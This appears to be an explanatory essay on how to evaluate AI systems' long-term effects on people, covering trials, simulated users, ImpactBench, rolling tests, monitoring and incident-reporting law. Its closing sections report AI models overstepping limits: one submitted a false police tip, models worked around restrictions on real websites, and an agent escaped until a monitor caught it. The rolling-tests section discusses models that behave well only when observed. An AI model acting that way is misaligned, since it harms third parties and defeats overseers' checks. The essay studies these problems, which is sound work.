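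The paper's example is the four-week ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues. The trial initially suggested that voice versions left people slightly less lonely. That evidence is now weaker, because their updated report found no significant effects of the voices and topics they assigned. Only the associations with heavier voluntary use remained.

### One programmer over six months

Mondal and Bhardwaj define an AI system's utility as a change in what a person can do:

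U(u, G, y, D, t) = C_after(u, G, y, D, t) − C_before(u, G, D, t)

Here u is the person, G the goal, y the AI system and its outputs, D the setting and t the time of measurement. C is a list of measured abilities, such as the quality of someone's decisions or how much they remember. For C_before, the evaluator can use the person's level before they had the system, which is meant to reveal lasting change, or their level without AI at time t, which reveals how much the system helps at that moment.

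In a hypothetical example, a programmer starts using a coding assistant in January. Her employer tests her then and again in July, with 20 small programming tasks and 20 programs that each contain a planted fault.

| | January, without AI | July, with AI | July, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 10 | 16 | 9 |
| Faults found | 12 | 14 | 9 |

In July, the assistant helps her complete 7 more tasks (16 rather than 9) and find 5 more faults (14 rather than 9). But without it, she now completes 1 fewer task than before (9 rather than 10) and finds 3 fewer faults (9 rather than 12). An employer who tested her only with the assistant would see an improvement on both measures.

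Comparing her July results with and without AI makes the assistant appear more useful the more her own skill declines. If she could complete only four tasks alone, the comparison would attribute 12 to the assistant. Her January level is an imperfect reference too, since she would probably have learned something in six months without the assistant. If similar programmers who worked alone improved to 13 tasks and 15 faults, the assistant has left her about four tasks and six faults behind them. Mondal and Bhardwaj call utility a counterfactual change, but neither of their two reference levels shows what she would have learned without the assistant. They also recommend a comparison group of people working alone, which can provide an estimate.

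Results by group also matter, because an average can hide harm to some groups. Suppose a company is considering a coding assistant for 5,000 engineers. The vendor reports that 89% of its code passes the tests and that engineers finish their work 32% faster. A fuller evaluation gives a utility of +0.4 for senior engineers, −0.3 for juniors and −0.5 for security review. If 70% of the engineers were senior and 30% junior, the average for those two groups would be +0.19, and the company might give the assistant to everyone.

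### Whose idea of welfare counts

Few people dispute that a programmer should be able to find faults in code. Evaluations of a general chatbot have to cover more of life, and somebody must decide what belongs in a good life.

Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*, built a benchmark with seven dimensions. Six, including health, relationships and financial stability, come from a framework by the Harvard researcher Tyler VanderWeele. The seventh is faith and spirituality. VanderWeele regarded religious community as a path to a good life but not one of its main components. Hilliard and colleagues added it partly because the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture, had found that people with an active faith tend to do better in other ways.

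This choice can change a model's score considerably, because the benchmark combines the dimensions with a geometric mean, which penalises a low score in any one of them. A model with 80 points in six dimensions and 20 in faith would get

(80⁶ × 20)^(1/7) ≈ 66

Without faith, it would score 80. The best of the 28 models Hilliard and colleagues tested scored 72, so a 14-point gap is large.

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, argue that users and communities should decide which goals an AI system pursues. Otherwise, a system designed to help people flourish can become paternalistic and steer them towards values they never chose. An evaluation could follow this principle by asking participants about their goals at the start and measuring progress towards them. However, Mitchell and colleagues point out that people's goals change over months, and a chatbot may be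 one of the causes. Someone who wanted to make friends in January may be content with a companion chatbot by July. Researchers would have to report progress towards both the old and new goals, and readers might still disagree about which matters more.

Judging a system by a person's own goals also leaves out its effects on everyone else. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want evaluations to count harm to other people and differences in whom a system affirms or challenges. They propose that providers offer an optional mode designed for long-term well-being, with a stated aim that the user can override. They concede that defaults and labels could still steer people. Disagreement about welfare is a good reason to publish each outcome separately, but evaluators should still measure outcomes such as hospital admissions, since almost everyone would want to know if a chatbot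 increased them.

### Five designs

Evaluators can follow systems and people in several ways, which differ in cost and in what they can establish.

| Design | Inputs | Output | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longitudinal trial | Volunteers whom researchers assign at random and test repeatedly | Average effect of a version of the product | Thousands of people for months | People drop out and products change |
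| Long-term control group | Users whom a provider keeps on an old or limited version | Combined effect of many changes | Running the old version | Users can switch to a rival product |
| Simulated users | A model with a persona and goals | Long artificial conversations | Computing | Real people may react differently |
| Rolling test | Dated records of past work | Failure rates for successive periods | Record-keeping and repeated training | A model may recognise the test |
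| Monitoring after release | Logs, complaints and incident reports | Failures in real use | Reviewers and privacy protection | No comparison group |

### The size of a year-long trial

A longitudinal trial assigns people to conditions at random and measures them repeatedly. It needs many participants to detect a small average effect, and a small average effect can still include serious harm to a few people.

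For an effect of d standard deviations, the earlier rule of thumb of about 16 / d² people per group comes from the formula

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance (its power) of detecting the effect. For d = 0.05,

n ≈ 15.7 / 0.0025 ≈ 6,300

The two groups together need about 12,600 people, more than three times as many as took part in Kirk and colleagues' two trials of friendly chatbots.

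All 12,600 participants must also finish the trial. *Living with AI Companions* surveyed Character.AI users, and only 37.1% of participants answered again about a year later. At that rate, a trial would have to recruit about 17,000 people per group. The results could still mislead if people harmed by the chatbot were more likely to drop out. Detecting the same effect within a subgroup that makes up a tenth of users would take ten times as many people.

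Measuring people's well-being at the start lets the trial use fewer people. If well-being at the start correlates at 0.7 with well-being at the end, adjusting for it removes about half of the variation (0.7² = 0.49), and the number needed per group falls from 6,300 to about 3,200.

Providers already run experiments of this size. *MATRI* (2026) describes a maternal health assistant whose developers randomly assigned 14,961 people to one version and 15,038 to another. Groups that large can reveal an effect as small as about 0.03 standard deviations. The developers counted users who never wrote a substantive message as having zero engagement instead of excluding them, so a version could not look better by losing its less interested users. However, they measured engagement rather than health, and their main analysis covered only 14 days. Extending the follow-up and asking some users about their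 health would have cost much more than the random assignment did.

Mondal and Bhardwaj concede that such evaluations are expensive, but argue for comparing their cost with that of the harm they prevent, such as injured patients or insecure software. This argument works well for medical products and companion chatbots with millions of users. It is weaker for a small developer, which may be unable to recruit 12,600 people at any price.

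### When the model changes during the trial

Providers usually replace their models before a year-long trial can end. OpenAI, for instance, released GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between November 2025 and March 2026. By the time researchers published the results of a year-long trial of GPT-5.1, hardly anyone would be using it.

Researchers can partly avoid this problem by testing a lasting feature of the product instead of one model. They could assign one group to a warm version of a chatbot and another to a neutral version, and give both groups each new model as it comes out. Over a year, the trial would measure the effect of warmth across several models, which is closer to what real users experience. Researchers could use the log of changes to check whether the effect shifted after an update. This approach doesn't work for features that didn't exist when the trial began, so a trial of a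 chatbot that only talks may tell them little about an agent that also handles people's money.

As a quicker supplement, Anderson and colleagues suggest rerunning the same well-being tests after each major update. They also want providers to invite users to complete established questionnaires days or weeks after a conversation. If a new model is much more flattering than the previous one, the repeated tests could reveal it within days, although the effects on people would still take time to appear.

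Mitchell and colleagues note that people in a trial may talk differently when they know researchers are reading their conversations, and that those who volunteer may differ from those who would refuse.

### Separating the system from everything else

Over a year, people change jobs, fall ill and end relationships. Random assignment deals with this well on average because such events happen in both groups. It works less well when one person's use of AI affects people in the other group.

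*Directional AI Advice* (2026) uses a design that can detect such spillovers. The study randomly divided 179 doctors into 117 whose patients might have access to a medical chatbot and 62 whose patients would not. It also randomized which patients of the 117 doctors got the chatbot. This produced three groups, each with about 5,800 to 6,000 completed visits. If doctors learn from patients who arrive with chatbot advice and begin to prescribe differently for everyone, prescriptions will also change for their patients without the chatbot. Comparing patients of the same doctors would then miss part of the effect, but the patients of the other 62 doctors would still provide an unaffected comparison group.

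The same idea could apply to schools or workplaces. A programmer without an assistant may still have to review code that her colleagues' assistants wrote, so a trial would be more informative if it assigned whole teams instead of individuals. Such a trial would need more people, because teammates tend to resemble one another.

### Long-term control groups

A provider that tests each change separately can miss their combined effect. To measure it, the provider can keep a long-term control group, as Facebook has, by withholding the changes from a random set of users for months or years. For a chatbot, the group might keep an early version without memory or daily reminders, and the provider would compare its members' sleep, friendships or unaided skills with those of other users.

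The result combines the effects of all the changes between the two versions, so researchers can't tell which change caused it. The provider also has to maintain the old version and decide whether to give the control group safety fixes. Withholding a fix for a known danger would be unethical, but providing it makes the two versions more alike.

Another difficulty is that people in the control group can get a similar chatbot elsewhere. Suppose the newer features reduce well-being by 0.05 standard deviations, and 30% of the control group starts using a rival product with the same features and effect. The measured difference shrinks to 0.035, and the provider needs about 12,800 people per group to detect it instead of 6,300. A large provider has enough users for this, but outsiders don't. Outsiders also can't check whether a company has published an unfavourable result unless the company registered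 the comparison in advance.

### How closely simulated users match people

Simulated users let researchers avoid both the wait and the need to recruit people. A language model plays a person based on a description and talks to the system under test, so a simulated year can take a few days. Because no real person is harmed, researchers can study conversations that would be unethical with volunteers.

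Current user simulators are easier to satisfy than real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* gives simulators a single score from 0 to 100 for how closely they match real people in communication style, information sharing, requests for clarification, reactions to errors, success rates and feedback. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Simulated customers tended to supply all their details at once, and when the agent made a mistake, they usually tried something else without complaining. More capable models were not reliably better simulators, since GPT-5 scored 72.4 and the older GPT-4o-mini scored 72.1.

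*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern by comparing 1,000 real conversations on 16 subjects, from job applications to mental health, with seven simulators' attempts at the same tasks. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while the simulators based on general-purpose models wrote between 309 and 2,102. These simulated users also revealed more about themselves and expressed joy more often. A model trained specifically to imitate users wrote only 90 words and used a much narrower vocabulary than real people.

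These comparisons concern single tasks. Simulating a year is harder because the simulated person has to change in believable ways. *E2Sim* (Gong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator in which users' goals and circumstances develop and actions can have delayed consequences. It checks whether the resulting lives are coherent. Coherence is necessary, but a coherent simulated life can still differ from what a real person would have done.

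In *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated children and adolescents using companion chatbots, and tested six models over 12,960 simulated days of interaction. Short tests underestimated the risks to development, and the estimate became stable only after 140 turns of conversation. This is good evidence that a short simulation can't replace a long one. The stable estimate could still be wrong, because the simulated child's psychological state changes according to the researchers' model of a child.

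Better personas may help. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026), which studies AI support for mental health, recommends starting from many different users and asking questions specific to the population. In its simulations, users' health literacy affected the assistant's style but did not contribute significantly to the differences in outcomes. Either health literacy matters little for those outcomes or the simulator fails to reproduce its effect, and only a comparison with real people could show which is true.

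Mondal and Bhardwaj say the sharpest objection to their own proposals is that a simulated user may share the blind spots of the model under test. They therefore wouldn't certify a system on the basis of simulations alone. Researchers would first calibrate the simulators against data from real deployments, then use them to look for plausible problems, such as a gradual loss of skill. This is a sensible role, but simulators can't replace the first long trials, which would have to supply the calibration data.

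### What ImpactBench measures

In October 2026, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, presented the broadest attempt so far to score models by their likely effects on people. It has 809 criteria from 26 benchmarks, one of which is Hilliard and colleagues' flourishing benchmark. Of these, 460 describe desirable behaviour, such as encouraging users to reflect on their own reasoning, and 349 describe harmful behaviour, such as fostering dependence. The test works as follows:

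1. A language model writes three scenarios for each criterion, and each scenario has a version for a teenager and one for an adult.
2. Claude Sonnet 5 plays the user for up to six turns. It has instructions to provoke a failure, for instance by repeating a request or mentioning a deadline.
3. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, reads the conversation and decides whether the behaviour occurred.
4. The model under test passes if it showed the desirable behaviour or avoided the harmful one.

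With ten models, this makes 809 × 3 × 2 × 10 = 48,540 conversations. The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant conversations and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1%. They did worst on learning and skills, where the rates were 45.9% and 16.3%.

In one conversation, a simulated user asked GPT-5.6 Terra for help choosing between a secure job and a more promising one in another city. The model first offered a way to weigh the options. When the user became frustrated and demanded an answer, it replied "Turn down this offer". After being challenged, it went back to discussing the trade-offs. Evaluating several turns is useful because a test of the first or last reply alone would have missed the instruction.

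Archiwaranguprok and colleagues checked the scores against expert opinion by having 19 outside experts review conversations for 18 of the 809 criteria. Where several experts had rated the same conversation, the majority rating matched the automatic judge's in 83.3% of cases. The experts agreed with one another less often, in 44% to 73% of paired ratings, depending on the criterion. In 20 of 33 assessments, they considered the example conversations an adequate test of the criterion.

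Nobody has yet checked the scores against outcomes in people. The experts judged transcripts, so they could confirm that a model had written a student's essay but not that the student learned less. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues describe the scores as proxies and acknowledge that a model's success on criteria about agency doesn't show that its users become more independent. They also acknowledge that their conversations can't represent slow processes such as dependence or loss of skill. The simulated users try to provoke failures, so the failure rates don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use.

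Researchers could begin to close this gap with a trial that randomly assigns people to spend six months using either GPT-5.6 Terra, which avoided harmful behaviour in 68.4% of the relevant conversations, or DeepSeek V4 Flash, which did so in 29.8%. If the scores measure what their name suggests, Terra's users should end up better off. But one pair of models would be too few to validate the scores as a surrogate for how users fare.

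### Rolling tests on dated records

Rolling tests follow the system instead of its users. Joudaki's essay *In Search of Lost Time* proposes testing AI models roughly as investors test a trading strategy on past prices. Evaluators keep a dated record of the system's tasks, tools, incentives, mistakes and their consequences. They train the model on the record up to a certain date, test it on the period that follows, then move the date forward and repeat. For example, a model trained on records through March would face April's tasks, and one trained through April would face May's. At each step, evaluators look for deception, manipulation and attempts to evade oversight. The resulting series of failure rates could reveal gradual deterioration.

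Joudaki supports the proposal with Takens' theorem, a result about systems that change over time according to a fixed rule. If d numbers describe the system's complete state, then 2d + 1 successive values of almost any single measurement are enough to reconstruct that state. For a swinging pendulum, the state consists of position and velocity, so d = 2 and five successive readings of its position are enough. A single reading wouldn't show which way the pendulum is moving.

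The theorem helps explain why histories contain more information than snapshots, but it gives little assurance about AI. It requires a rule that stays fixed, and updates change the rule. It also assumes the system doesn't manipulate the measurements. Joudaki acknowledges both limits. Even if neither limit applied, a model whose state took a million numbers to describe could require about two million readings.

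Old records also reflect the consequences of an earlier system's decisions. If that system refused a refund and the new one grants it, the record doesn't show how the customer would have responded to the refund, so an evaluator can replay the decision but has to simulate everything after it.

The most serious limit is that a system may behave well only while someone watches. Joudaki compares a kind person with one who merely acts kindly, and expects the actor to slip eventually through boredom, temptation or fatigue, but concedes that "A perfect actor might keep acting". A language model doesn't get tired in this way. If it recognises every check and misbehaves only elsewhere, a thousand days of good behaviour under observation are exactly as likely as they would be from a safe model, so even a long record gives no reason to think the model safe.

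Long observation can catch models that fake good behaviour imperfectly. If a model fails to recognise one check in 100 and misbehaves in each of those, the chance that it passes 300 independent checks is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. This depends on the checks being varied and unannounced, since a model might recognise all 300 if they were similar. The hardest checks to recognise are drawn from the model's real work, through monitoring after release.

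### Monitoring and private data

Monitoring records what a system does in real use, including problems that nobody thought to test for, but it lacks a comparison that would help identify their cause. Mondal and Bhardwaj give the example of medicine, where monitoring may reveal that an AI tool is failing but not whether the fault lies with the model, the doctors' use of it or the hospital's routines. They propose that developers specify the outcomes, groups and comparisons before release, so that later monitoring could distinguish between such causes.

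Following people over time also requires private data. *Remembering Is Not Enough* argues that the best evidence on long-term effects is in people's real conversations over months and years. Collecting these conversations threatens people's privacy, the paper says, but without them nobody can evaluate AI as people actually use it. Mitchell and colleagues add that companies hold most of this data. They point to schemes in which users donate their conversation histories, and recommend renewing people's consent during a long study instead of relying on a form from the first day.

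They also mention local differential privacy, which adds random noise to each person's data before it leaves their device. In a simple version, each device reports truthfully half the time whether its user shows a warning sign, and otherwise gives a random yes or no. If 2% of users show the sign, the share of yes reports will be

0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.26

The company knows how the noise works, so it can calculate the 2%, but it can't be sure about any one person or identify someone who needs help. In this example, it needs about 39 times as many users for an equally precise estimate, which is feasible for a service with millions of users but not for an academic trial.

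### Duties to monitor and report

The EU's AI Act already makes some monitoring compulsory. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to track and document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for the first report, including two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm to health.

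Articles 72 and 73 contain similar duties for high-risk systems, such as those that help employers choose staff. Providers must collect data on performance throughout a system's life and normally report serious incidents within 15 days. The rules for high-risk systems were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. In the United States, California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state, also within 15 days.

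These rules suit sudden events better than slow ones. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights. A gradual loss of skill or friendships would rarely meet this definition, and it does not happen on a particular day. A provider could therefore report every incident on time without measuring what years of use do to people.

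Sudden events can also go unnoticed. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic notified the police 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News's *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The police, who had marked the tip as spam, called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

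Anthropic described this and other cases in an October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, and in most cases had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

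The false tip did little damage, and it probably wouldn't count as a serious incident under the EU's definition. The delay matters more than the tip. A fault that occurs once a day and goes unnoticed for 81 days happens 81 times before anyone can correct it. Legal deadlines don't shorten the time before discovery if, like those in the EU's code, they start only when the provider learns of the incident. The monitor that caught OpenAI's escaping agent in September took 15 minutes, but it was checking for internet access, which is easy to recognise. A plausible message in an online form is much harder to distinguish from legitimate work.
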